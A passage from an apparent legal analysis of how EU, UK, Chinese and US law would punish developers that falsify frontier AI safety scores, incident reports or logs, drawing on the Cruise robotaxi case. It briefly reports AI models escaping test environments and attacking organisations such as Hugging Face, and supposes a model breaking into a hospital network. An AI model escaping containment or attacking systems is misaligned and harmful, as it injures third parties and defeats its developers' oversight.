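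The size of the fine depends on the "nature, gravity and duration" of the violation, but Article 101 contains no formula. A score that concealed a crossed risk threshold for 90 days should bring a larger fine than a typing error corrected within a week, because the violation is graver and lasted longer. The maximum is the same in both cases, whereas under the FRONTIER Act bill it could rise by $1 million a day. The Commission must also take into account any commitments the developer made in a code of practice. Before it imposes a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

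A false incident report is slightly harder to punish under Article 101, because the clause on false information covers responses to requests, and a developer files an incident report on its own initiative. The Commission could argue that a false report lacks the "relevant information" that Article 55 requires. That would violate the act and carry the same 3% maximum fine, so the choice of clause would matter much less than under the American bill.

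The AI Act has a bigger gap on false public statements, because it has no general ban on them like California's. If a developer published the false figure of 47 in a system card and the Commission never asked about it, the Commission would have to show that the developer had violated some other duty.

### The lower maximum for AI products

Article 99 sets a lower maximum fine for false information about AI products, as opposed to the models inside them. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a national authority, or to one of the outside bodies that certify high-risk products, can be fined up to 1% of its worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher. For the company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €200 million. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline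 Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so a small start-up with no turnover would apparently face no fine for lying under this article.

Article 99 gives much fuller guidance on amounts. Its ten factors include the number of people affected, the damage they suffered, the company's profit from the violation, whether the company reported itself, and whether it acted intentionally or negligently. Oddly, the article with the higher maximum for false information offers less guidance. Article 99 does not explicitly require intent or negligence for a fine, but the Court of Justice read that requirement into similarly worded data-protection rules in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) and would probably do the same here.

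The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the EU's AI Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. It did not change Article 101. It kept the 1% and €7.5 million figures in Article 99 but extended the "whichever is lower" rule to somewhat larger companies.

They also gave the AI Office authority over most AI products whose maker, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model. Under the final text (Council of the European Union, 2026), the 1% maximum applies to a false answer to the AI Office about such a product. A lie about a frontier model could therefore cost a developer three times as much as a lie about a chatbot built on it. Many safety tests cover both, so a developer accused of lying would have a strong reason to argue that the question was about the chatbot.

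Investigators, however, have stronger powers over products than over models. For products, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and order it to preserve documents. It can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies with a formal information request, about €2.7 million a day for the company in the example. Articles 91 and 92 give it no comparable power to search offices for records about models, which is a weakness because the best evidence of a falsified evaluation is usually an internal log.

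The AI Office can question a company about its products informally or by a binding decision. A company may ignore an informal question, but it can be fined for an incorrect or misleading reply.

### Requests to AI companies since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first information requests that month. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on August 26 that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives a later date, August 29, and describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other asked unnamed developers about security, independent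 evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) notes that such requests come before any formal investigation.

The European Commission did not at first say which companies it had asked for information, but it later confirmed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Both companies had disclosed that their models broke out of tests over the summer and attacked other organisations, among them Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Commission wanted more detail and asked whether the attacks had affected any organisation based in the EU.

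Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or January, according to unnamed Bloomberg sources cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Neither company immediately responded to Bloomberg. None of these accounts alleges that either company gave a false answer.

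If proceedings open, the companies may argue that the AI Act does not cover models that are still in testing, a view some legal experts hold, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. In the same article, a Commission official largely agreed about ordinary tests, but said the act applies once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Even if the companies won that argument, a false answer could be risky, because the Commission can request whatever information it needs to assess compliance. It could plausibly say that it needed the facts of an escape to decide whether the act applied.

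### What could apply in the United Kingdom

The UK has no statute that requires frontier developers to publish evaluations or report incidents involving their models, so prosecutors would have to rely on more general laws. Many other countries have similar gaps. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

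The Fraud Act 2006, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, makes it a crime to dishonestly make a false statement to gain money or property or to cause someone else to lose it. The speaker must know that the statement is, or might be, untrue or misleading. A sales executive who knowingly gave a bank the false score of 47 to win a contract would fit this definition well and could face up to ten years in prison. Since September 2025, a large company can also face an unlimited fine if an employee commits fraud to benefit the company, unless the company had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

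Lying to the government is harder to prosecute as fraud if no money is involved. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, and no offence deals specifically with lying to it. A prosecutor could argue that a developer lied to sell its model sooner, but would have to prove that intention. Withholding information would count as fraud only if the developer had a legal duty to disclose it.

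Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can send a company a notice demanding information. Anyone who responds with information that is false in a material respect commits an offence if they know it is false or are reckless about whether it is, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. Deliberately destroying or altering the requested information is also an offence. Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for the reply, and prosecutors can charge that manager for failing to take all reasonable steps to prevent a false answer.

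A company's answers to Ofcom must be accurate in all material respects. If they are not, Ofcom can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, without going to a criminal court or proving that the company lied. In March 2025 Ofcom fined the company behind OnlyFans £1.05 million under an earlier law with a similar duty. The company had told Ofcom that its age-checking tool challenged anyone who appeared to be under 23, when the actual setting was 20. It had discovered the error and reported it to Ofcom itself. An AI developer could easily make the same kind of mistake about a safeguard.

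The Online Safety Act may not cover every AI developer, because it applies mainly to search engines and to services where users share content with one another. A chatbot that searches the web or lets users share its output may be covered, but a simple one-to-one chatbot may not be. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots. Ofcom can also question other people who appear to have information it needs, which could include a developer that supplies a model to a social network. But it can ask only for information relevant to its online safety work. It could demand test results on how often a chatbot produces illegal images, but would struggle to justify asking how well an unreleased model breaks into computers.

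### China's rules on reporting incidents

China's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures took effect on November 1, 2025. They cover companies, including AI developers, that run networks in China or provide services through them, and they set much shorter deadlines than the American or European rules. Most companies must report a relatively serious incident to the provincial cyberspace regulator within four hours, but operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. A company that cannot establish the cause in time may file the basic facts first and add the rest later, and must submit a full review within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

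An incident under these rules must harm a network, an information system, or the data and applications on it. A model that deceived its testers without damaging anything would not qualify as an incident. Relatively serious incidents include a leak of more than a million people's personal information and direct losses of more than 5 million yuan. If a model broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital would clearly have to report a serious break-in, but it is less clear whether the developer would.

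Under the measures, a company faces heavier punishment if it reports an incident late, omits it, lies about it or conceals it, and major harm results. Regulators may reduce or waive punishment if the company had taken reasonable precautions, dealt with the incident effectively and reported it on time. The fines are set by China's Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 1, 2026. A company that fails to report as required can be fined 10,000 to 50,000 yuan, rising to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) if the consequences are exceptionally serious, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. The managers and staff directly responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan each.

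Chinese regulators can punish a late report without proving intent. Under the country's general law on administrative penalties, a company avoids a penalty if it proves that it was not at fault. A report that regulators call false or concealed presumably involves some knowledge on the company's part. China has a separate crime of concealing workplace accidents, but the cybersecurity measures create no crime of their own.

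False safety evaluations fall under separate, weaker rules. Developers of many public AI services must file details of their algorithms with the cyberspace regulator. If a company uses false materials to register, the regulator can revoke the registration and, in serious cases, fine the company up to 100,000 yuan. Losing the registration would harm a large developer far more than the fine.

### One false score in three jurisdictions

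| Law | Mental state | Maximum for a company | Penalties for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 101 (models) | Intent or negligence | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None for employees |
| EU, Article 99 (products) | Probably intent or negligence | 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher; the lower figure for smaller companies | National law may add penalties |
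| UK, Online Safety Act, Ofcom fine | None | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher | None |
| UK, Online Safety Act, criminal offence | Knowledge or recklessness | Unlimited fine | Up to two years in prison |
| UK, Fraud Act | Dishonesty and intent to cause a gain or loss | Unlimited fine | Up to ten years in prison |
| China, incident reporting | Fault, which the company must disprove | 10 million yuan | Fine of up to 1 million yuan |

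Britain has the highest percentage in the table, but its penalty would probably not apply to the false hacking score, since Ofcom would have little reason to ask for the score. China's incident rules would not apply either, because a test result is not an incident. Only the EU has a penalty designed for this lie. An executive who knowingly signed the false reply to Brussels could expose the company to a fine of up to €600 million, but would face no personal fine or prison sentence under the AI Act. If the same executive used the false score to sell the model to a London bank, he or she could face up to ten years in prison.

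## Federal crimes of false statement and evidence tampering, and the Cruise case

The threat of prison for lying about a safety test comes from older federal laws against deceiving the government and tampering with evidence, not from California's SB 53 or the proposed FRONTIER Act.

Four sections of Title 18, the federal criminal code, matter most. Section 1001 covers false statements, section 1519 covers falsified and destroyed records, and sections 1505 and 1512(c) cover obstruction of official proceedings. None mentions AI, and each applies only where the lie or tampering involves federal business. In 2024, prosecutors brought a charge of this kind against Cruise, a robotaxi company that omitted the worst part of a crash from its report to a federal safety agency. The case is the closest precedent for punishing an AI developer over a safety report.

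### Section 1001: false statements

Section 1001 makes it a crime to lie to the federal government about something that could affect its work. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or eight if the offence involves terrorism. The Sixth Circuit's *False Statements to the United States Government*, a set of model jury instructions from the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, lists five things that prosecutors must prove:

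- the defendant made a statement, in speech or in writing;
- the statement was false;
- the statement was material;
- the defendant acted "knowingly and willfully";
- the statement concerned a matter within the jurisdiction of a branch of the federal government.

A lie can be material even if no official believes it. If a developer tells the Commerce Department that its model solved 47 hacking tasks when it solved 57, the lie is material even if the official reading it already knows the real score.

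The willfulness requirement makes the crime much narrower than SB 53's ban. Under the Sixth Circuit instructions, people act willfully if they know that the statement is false and that making it is unlawful, even if they don't know which law they are breaking. A company that reports 47 because of a bug it should have caught may owe a civil penalty in California, but it has not committed this crime. An executive who strongly suspects that the log is wrong and deliberately avoids opening it is at greater risk of conviction, because a jury may treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

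Prosecutors can charge a person with causing a false statement that someone else submits. For example, they can charge an engineer who changes a figure from 57 to 47 if an unsuspecting colleague then sends it to an agency.

Section 1001 also punishes concealing a fact, but only if the defendant had a legal duty to disclose it and hid it by a "trick, scheme, or device", meaning an act intended to deceive. A developer that keeps quiet about an alarming test result commits no offence under this clause if it has no duty to report the result.

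Careful wording can also defeat a charge. The appeals court has held that an answer to an ambiguous question cannot support a conviction if it may be literally true. If an official asks whether a model "passed its cyber tests", a developer whose model passed one run out of five could answer "yes" and later argue that it meant the passing run. But prosecutors can rely on a falsehood that a document only implies. A form headed "complete results of all required tests" implies that nothing is missing, so a developer that returned it with only the best run would have a much weaker defence.

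Section 1001 covers false statements to Congress more narrowly than false statements to agencies. Apart from administrative matters such as payment claims and legally required filings, it applies only to statements in an investigation or review under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress. It would cover a false answer to a committee investigating a model's escape, but might not cover a false answer to a senator who wrote to the developer on their own initiative.

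### Section 1519: falsified and destroyed records

*18 U.S.C. § 1519* carries up to 20 years in prison, four times the usual maximum for a false statement. It applies to anyone who knowingly alters, destroys, conceals or falsifies a record to "impede, obstruct, or influence" a federal investigation or the proper administration of a federal matter. The investigation need not have started, since the section also covers tampering "in relation to or contemplation of" a federal matter.

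The section has no materiality requirement, so changing a score from 83 to 82 would be enough if the person who did it meant to influence an investigation. The difficulty for prosecutors is proving that intent. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, the model jury instruction *19.4 Obstruction of Justice* requires obstruction to have been a substantial purpose of the defendant's, though it need not have been the only or main one. An engineer who deleted transcripts partly to save storage and partly to keep them from the FBI could still be guilty.

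A defendant can be convicted without knowing that the matter is a federal one, but not for a failed attempt to tamper with evidence. In *United States v. Katakis* (2015), the Ninth Circuit upheld an acquittal because prosecutors had not proved that a man who meant to delete his emails had actually done so. Moving emails to a "deleted items" folder did not count as concealing them.

Congress passed section 1519 in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and it emerged that its auditor had destroyed documents. Federal law already prohibited persuading someone else to destroy evidence but left a gap for people who destroyed it themselves. Section 1519 closed that gap for "any record, document, or tangible object".

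The Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of "tangible object" in *Yates v. United States* (2015). Prosecutors accused John Yates, a commercial fisherman, of having undersized red grouper thrown overboard after an officer found them on his boat, and they argued that a fish is a tangible object. Five justices rejected that reading, and the lead opinion limited the term to things people use to record or preserve information. Justice Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, argued that a fisherman who dumps the fish is as blameworthy as one who shreds the log of his catch.

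*Yates* makes little difference to most safety evaluations, because logs, transcripts and memos are plainly records and a hard drive exists to preserve information. It could matter if a developer asks volunteers to grow a harmless virus with a model's help, to find out how much the model would help someone grow a dangerous one. Section 1519 applies if the developer destroys the lab notebooks to mislead a federal investigation, but if it destroys the virus samples, it can argue that they, like the fish in *Yates*, are not used to record or preserve information.

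It is less clear whether a model's weights count as a record. A developer that deleted the escaped version of a model so that nobody could test it again might claim that the weights were a product, not a record. Prosecutors would probably win by arguing that weights are data stored on drives built to store data.

### Sections 1505 and 1512(c): obstruction of proceedings

Section 1505 punishes anyone who "corruptly" obstructs a pending proceeding before a federal department or agency, or an inquiry by either house of Congress or one of its committees. The maximum sentence is again five years, or eight for an offence involving terrorism, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 18*. Congress defined "corruptly" for this section in 1996 as acting with an improper purpose, according to *1725. Protection Of Government Processes*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice guide for prosecutors. The definition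 expressly includes making false statements and withholding or destroying documents.

Section 1505 covers obstruction of a "pending" agency proceeding, so a developer that destroys its logs the day before the proceeding opens has not violated this section, even if its motive is obvious.

Section 1512(c) carries up to 20 years in prison. Its first clause covers anyone who corruptly alters, destroys or conceals a record, document "or other object" to keep it out of an official proceeding or make it unreliable there. The second covers anyone who "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes" such a proceeding. Both clauses include attempts, so a failed deletion that section 1519 would not cover can still be a crime under section 1512(c). The first clause also covers physical objects of every kind, including the virus samples.

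The main limit on section 1512(c) is its requirement of an official proceeding. That term includes federal court cases, grand juries, proceedings in Congress and agency proceedings authorised by law. The Congressional Research Service's *Fischer v. United States* (2024) explains that a number of courts require more formality than a "mere investigation". As Kagan pointed out, an FBI investigation therefore counts as a federal matter under section 1519 but generally not as an official proceeding under section 1512(c). The proceeding need not have begun when the defendant acts, but appeals courts require a link between the conduct and the proceeding, and a vague fear of being sued one day is not enough. One trial court described the link as knowing that one's actions would likely affect a particular proceeding.

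In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court narrowed the second clause. Prosecutors had used it against Joseph Fischer, who was accused of joining the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol while Congress was certifying the presidential election. The court held, six to three, that the clause covers only conduct that impairs, or attempts to impair, the availability or integrity of things used in the proceeding, such as records and documents.

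The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Fischer v. United States* (2024) would not help a developer that falsified a log. According to the publisher's summary of the decision, the clause still covers creating false evidence, as well as interfering with witness testimony or "intangible information". The decision would help a company that locked its doors to keep officials out of a hearing but did not touch any evidence. It also makes the clause a poor fit for a company that lobbies to delay an inquiry.

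### Where each charge would fit

The table shows how the four provisions apply to four kinds of misconduct at a frontier developer, assuming that someone at the company lied or deleted the records on purpose.

| Conduct | 1001 | 1519 | 1505 | 1512(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False incident report to a federal agency | Yes, if material | Yes, if meant to influence how the agency handles the incident | Only if a proceeding is pending | Only if aimed at a formal proceeding |
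| False answer to a federal model evaluator | Yes, if material | Probably, if in writing | Probably not | Probably not |
| Logs deleted before an inquiry | Rarely | Yes, if the deletion succeeded and was meant to obstruct a federal matter | No | Only if a particular formal proceeding was foreseeable |
| False report sent only to a state | Usually not | Only if meant to influence a matter that is also federal | Usually not | Rarely |

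### A false incident report to a federal agency

Suppose a developer's model breaks into a hospital's network and copies patient records. The developer writes to the Commerce Department that the model scanned the network but took nothing. Section 1001 fits this lie well because the department could act differently if it knew about the theft. The developer cannot excuse the lie by pointing out that no law required it to write.

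The case is harder if the developer doesn't lie. It might write in its letter only that the model "scanned a hospital network." That sentence is true, and the concealment clause applies only if the developer had a legal duty to disclose the rest. The lack of a broad federal reporting duty therefore also weakens the criminal law. A prosecutor would have to argue that the developer implied its letter was a full account, which is much easier if the developer was answering a question on a form about what the model had taken.

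Charging the company under section 1519 would avoid the argument about materiality and quadruple the maximum sentence, but prosecutors would have to prove that the company wrote the letter to influence how the government handled the incident. The recipient could also matter, because section 1001 covers the whole executive branch, while section 1519 refers to a "department or agency". A developer that lied to the White House's Super Intelligence Force might argue that a task force is neither. Prosecutors could answer that the FBI has authority to investigate the same break-in, so the letter still concerned a matter within an agency's jurisdiction.

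### A false answer to a government evaluator

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Suppose one of its evaluators asks a company for the model it is about to release, and the company sends a weaker version and writes that this is the model it plans to release.

The company's lawyers might argue that a voluntary test lies outside federal jurisdiction because the evaluator cannot order the company to do anything. The U.S. Department of Justice's *903. False Statements, Concealment*, another archived guide, describes lack of federal jurisdiction as a common defence to section 1001. That defence would probably fail here. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of a man who had falsely told the FBI that his wife had been kidnapped, even though the FBI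 only investigates and does not decide cases. The court distinguished an agency's "official, authorized functions" from matters peripheral to its business, and testing models is an official function of an office set up for that purpose.

Prosecutors would have more trouble proving a false statement if the evaluator's question was loosely worded. A company asked "Is this the version you plan to release?" can answer "yes" and change its plans the next day. The government has to prove that the answer was false when the company gave it and that the company knew this at the time. An evaluator would do better to ask in writing which version the company supplied, when it last trained that version and whether a stronger one exists.

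Section 1519 might apply to a false written answer or a doctored log. The statute covers investigations and the "proper administration of any matter" within an agency's jurisdiction, so prosecutors could reasonably argue that it applies to a voluntary test. However, the Ninth Circuit instruction mentions only investigations, and a voluntary test is not obviously an investigation. Section 1519 would not cover a spoken lie, because it falsifies no record. Sections 1505 and 1512(c) would rarely help prosecutors, since a voluntary technical test does not look like a proceeding.

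Lying to a private evaluator is usually not a federal false-statement crime. It could become one if the evaluator is gathering information for a federal agency, because the statement does not have to be made directly to the government, or even reach it. The company does not have to know about the federal connection, but it must know that its conduct is unlawful in some way.

### Evaluation logs deleted before an inquiry

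Suppose a developer publishes the false hacking score of 47, and three weeks later a newspaper reports that a federal agency may investigate. That evening an executive has the transcripts deleted.

Section 1519 squarely covers this conduct, even if the agency had not opened an investigation or asked for the transcripts, as long as the executive wanted to keep them from a federal inquiry that he or she expected. The timing would be strong evidence of that intent. It would be much weaker evidence if the company's software automatically deleted every transcript after 30 days and had deleted these on schedule. If the executive noticed the news story and deliberately let the schedule run, a prosecutor would have to argue that failing to stop an automatic deletion amounts to knowingly destroying a record. That argument is plausible but far from certain to succeed, and a written order to preserve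 the files would strengthen it.

The federal matter could also be hard to identify. No federal law required the company to run the test or keep the transcripts. But if the company used the false score to sell the model, the Federal Trade Commission would have authority to investigate possible deception of consumers. If the model never left the company and nobody outside heard about the test, prosecutors might struggle to name a federal matter that the deletion could have obstructed.

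A backup could defeat the charge under section 1519. If every transcript survived on another server, the defence would cite *Katakis* and argue that the executive had destroyed nothing. Prosecutors could reply that deleting one copy of a record still destroys that copy, or turn to section 1512(c), which covers attempts. Under section 1512(c), they would need to show that the executive foresaw a particular official proceeding, such as a grand jury. A newspaper report of a possible agency investigation might not be enough to show this.

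Section 1001 would add little, because deleting a file is not a statement and the concealment clause requires a duty to disclose. But executives who destroy evidence often have to explain its absence later. If the executive told federal agents that the transcripts had never existed, that lie would be a separate crime under Section 1001.

### A false report sent only to a state

Section 1001 generally does not apply if a developer sends a false incident report only to California's Office of Emergency Services, because no federal agency has authority over the state's reporting system.

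Federal jurisdiction can cover a report made to a state if a federal agency shares authority over the subject. In *United States v. Wright* (1993), an appeals court allowed the federal prosecution of a man who had given false water-quality data to Oklahoma officials. The state ran the programme, but the Environmental Protection Agency kept the power to enforce drinking-water standards there. No federal agency has a comparable role under SB 53. Section 1001 would probably apply if a federal frontier law had states collect the reports under a federal agency's supervision.

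Section 1519 can apply even to false reports that are local documents. In *United States v. Gonzalez* (2018), Los Angeles County sheriff's deputies had beaten a jail visitor and written false reports about it. The deputies argued that they could be convicted only if prosecutors proved they knew the matter was federal. The Ninth Circuit disagreed and upheld their convictions, because the FBI can investigate civil-rights violations by local police.

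A frontier developer could be in a similar position. If foreign spies stole a model's weights and someone died as a result, the developer would have to report the theft to California, and the FBI could also investigate it. An executive who falsified the state report to mislead whoever investigated could violate section 1519 even without having the FBI in mind. If the incident involved no federal crime or regulated activity, though, section 1519 would not apply, and prosecutors would have to look to state law.

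Three crimes in California's Penal Code could apply, including those in sections 115 and 134. Section 115 makes it a felony to knowingly offer a false "instrument" for filing in a public office. In *People v. Powers* (2004), a state appeals court applied it to false fishing records that a boat captain had filed with the wildlife agency, even though the word "instrument" suggests a deed or a mortgage. An incident report seems similar to those records, although a developer would contest the comparison. Section 134 makes it a felony to prepare a false or backdated record for use in a trial or official inquiry. It would cover an executive who expected an inquiry and changed the recorded date of an incident's discovery from the 1st of the month to the 20th.

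California's law on destroying evidence is far weaker. Section 135 makes it a misdemeanour to destroy or conceal a record that is "about to be produced" in a trial, inquiry or investigation. The usual maximum for a misdemeanour is six months in jail, while deleting the same transcripts could bring up to 20 years in prison under federal section 1519. A developer that deleted them before anyone planned an inquiry might not violate section 135 at all.

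New York has a better law for false filings. Anyone who knowingly files a written instrument containing false information with a public office commits a misdemeanour, or a felony with a maximum sentence of four years if they intended to defraud the state. Suppressing or altering physical evidence that one expects to be used in an official proceeding is a separate felony. Illinois's obstruction law would often not apply, because it requires an intent to prevent an arrest or to obstruct the prosecution or defence of a person. A developer that misled a civil regulator only to avoid a penalty might not have that intent.

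More than 15 states have tampering laws based on the Model Penal Code, a template that legal scholars published in 1962, according to Kagan. The template covers altering or destroying a record to thwart an official investigation, and using a false record to mislead the officials conducting it. Like the federal laws, it works best when an investigation has started or someone expects one. A routine safety filing may come before any investigation, so a law against false filings is more useful for such filings than a tampering law.

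### What Cruise left out

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors failed to detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* puts the car's speed at about 7 miles an hour. She suffered serious injuries.

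Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees met NHTSA officials by video call the morning after the crash and described it without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed the dragging, but technical problems stopped that part from playing.

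That afternoon Cruise filed a report due within one day of the crash. The form asked for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise's description left out the dragging. Employees also gave NHTSA a copy of the full video that day, so the agency could see what the false written report omitted. Cruise filed another report ten days after the crash and did not correct the omission.

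California acted first, suspending Cruise's driverless permits within weeks. The Department of Motor Vehicles accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, but Cruise said it had shown officials the full video. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, later fined Cruise $112,500 to settle allegations that the company had covered up the incident, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

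Cruise also hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published the firm's findings in January 2024. The firm found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the morning call with NHTSA. Staff had planned to let the video "speak for itself", and when the video failed to play, they did not describe the dragging. The firm criticised Cruise's leadership and its hostility to regulators, but it did not find that anyone had set out to deceive them.

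NHTSA and Cruise settled the civil matter in September 2024. Cruise paid $1.5 million and agreed to submit a plan for reporting crashes properly. According to ABC News' *NHTSA*, the settlement would last two years, and the agency could extend it for a third. Cruise faced stricter reporting requirements during that time.

On November 14, 2024, federal prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation, which is the wording of section 1519. Cruise admitted the charge under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges but drop them if the company meets set conditions. Cruise had to pay a $500,000 fine, cooperate with government investigations, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. If it broke the agreement, prosecutors could take the charge to court.

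### The price of the omission

The three government penalties total $2,112,500. Cruise's other losses from the crash were far larger. Claims Journal reports that its parent company, General Motors, settled with the injured woman for at least $8 million. Cruise's chief executive and another co-founder resigned, and the company fired nine executives and cut a quarter of its staff.

The fine matched the standard federal maximum, even though it looks small. A company convicted of a felony generally faces a fine of up to $500,000, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is greater. Prosecutors could have tried to prove a larger gain, perhaps from keeping robotaxis on the road for a few more weeks, but the calculation would have been contentious.

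Prosecutors also cited reasons for the lenient resolution. Cruise had offered to cooperate after learning of the government's investigation, shared some legally privileged documents, made witnesses available and published the results of its own inquiry. It no longer employed the people it had identified as responsible.

In 2015 the U.S. Department of Justice charged General Motors itself with wire fraud and a scheme to conceal a safety defect from NHTSA. That case also ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, but GM forfeited $900 million, 1,800 times Cruise's criminal fine. The ordinary limit on criminal fines did not apply because the money was forfeited in a parallel civil action. A frontier developer that used false safety claims to sell a model could face the same combination of concealment and fraud charges.

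### Why prosecutors could prove it

The reporting form made the prosecutors' case much easier because it asked for details from after the initial impact, which obviously included the car dragging a woman for 20 feet. Nobody could plausibly call the question ambiguous or the omission a matter of professional judgment. Because Cruise had a duty to report, it also could not argue that it had been free to stay silent.

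The facts were just as clear, because the video showed the dragging and Cruise's own inquiry established who had known about it and when. Even without the video, the company could not have hidden the crash completely, because a woman was injured and emergency crews responded. The second report was also damaging. The rush to meet a one-day deadline might explain an omission in the first report, but Cruise had another nine days to correct the account and didn't.

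Intent was the weakest part of the case. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same afternoon it filed the false report, which a company trying to hide the video's contents would be unlikely to do. Its lawyers could have argued to a jury that the report was careless and that staff assumed NHTSA would watch the footage. Prosecutors would have answered that the company chose to leave the most damaging fact out of every written account. Cruise's admission meant that no jury had to decide. The case is therefore good evidence that prosecutors will bring this charge over a safety report, but weaker evidence that they could win a contested trial.

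A falsified AI evaluation would be harder to prosecute than Cruise's false report on almost every point. No federal form requires a frontier developer to list its safety test results, so omitting one breaks no federal reporting duty. A hacking test in a sealed computer environment injures nobody and leaves no witnesses outside the company, and the developer may hold the only copy of the log. Whether a car dragged someone is a plain question of fact, but whether a test score is false can depend on the testing method.

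Incidents resemble the Cruise case more closely than secret tests do. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the July 2026 attack by AI models, so it could contradict a false account. If a model escaped but stayed inside the developer's own network, prosecutors would face the same problems as they would with a secret test.

Congress could close much of the gap by requiring developers to report the result of every run of a specified test, along with the model version and settings. A developer that left out its worst run would then be in much the same position as Cruise was on the afternoon of October 3.

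## Fraud and consumer-deception law, and California's suit against OpenAI

A lie about a safety test can be a crime or a civil violation even if no government agency sees it. Fraud and consumer-deception laws protect people who pay for things, so these laws can cover a false score shown to a bank, an investor or a ChatGPT subscriber. California used one of these laws when it sued OpenAI in November 2026.

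Suppose a bank pays a frontier developer $10 million for a year's use of its model after seeing the false hacking score of 47. Investors, a federal agency and ordinary subscribers also see it before they pay, and a different law protects each of them.

| Law | Who is deceived | Mental state | Role of money or reliance | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud | Anyone with money or property | Intent to defraud | The lie must aim at money or property but need not succeed | Up to 20 years in prison, fines, forfeiture |
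| Securities fraud (Rule 10b-5) | Buyers and sellers of shares | Intent or, in civil cases, recklessness | Private investors must prove reliance and loss; the government need not | Damages, civil penalties, up to 20 years in prison |
| Securities Act, section 11 | Buyers of shares in a public offering | None for the company | Buyers usually need not prove reliance | Compensation for the fall in price |
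| False Claims Act | The federal government as a payer | Knowledge, deliberate ignorance or recklessness | The lie must be material to payment | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty per claim |
| FTC Act | Consumers, including business customers | None | The claim must be likely to mislead and matter to buyers | An order to stop; refunds in some cases |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | The public | None | A private plaintiff must have lost money or property; the state need not show a loss | Injunction, refunds, up to $2,500 per violation in government suits |

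### Wire fraud when the customer loses nothing

Wire fraud is the most flexible of these crimes. It covers any use of an interstate phone call, email or website in a scheme to obtain money or property through material lies. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the lie was material but don't have to prove that the victim relied on it or lost anything. If the bank's compliance officer distrusted the score and stopped the purchase, the executive who sent the score could still be guilty.

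*Kousisis v. United States* (2025) largely prevents the developer from defending itself by arguing that the model worked, that the bank used it for a year without a break-in, and that the service was worth $10 million. In that case, a painting contractor and its manager, Stamatios Kousisis, had won contracts from Pennsylvania's transport department to work on a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. The contracts required them to use a disadvantaged business, and they said they would buy paint supplies from one, but that business only passed invoices along for a fee. Although the painting was satisfactory, the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions. It held that a person who uses a material lie to get someone into a deal can commit fraud even without intending to cause a financial loss.

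The case did not settle how important a lie has to be to count as fraud. Our developer could say that the bank wanted the model to sort loan applications and would have paid the same for one that scored 57. That argument would be reasonable if the contract had no terms on hacking, but hopeless if it required a score of 50 or below. Buyers can therefore make fraud much easier to prove by writing the safety figures they care about into their contracts.

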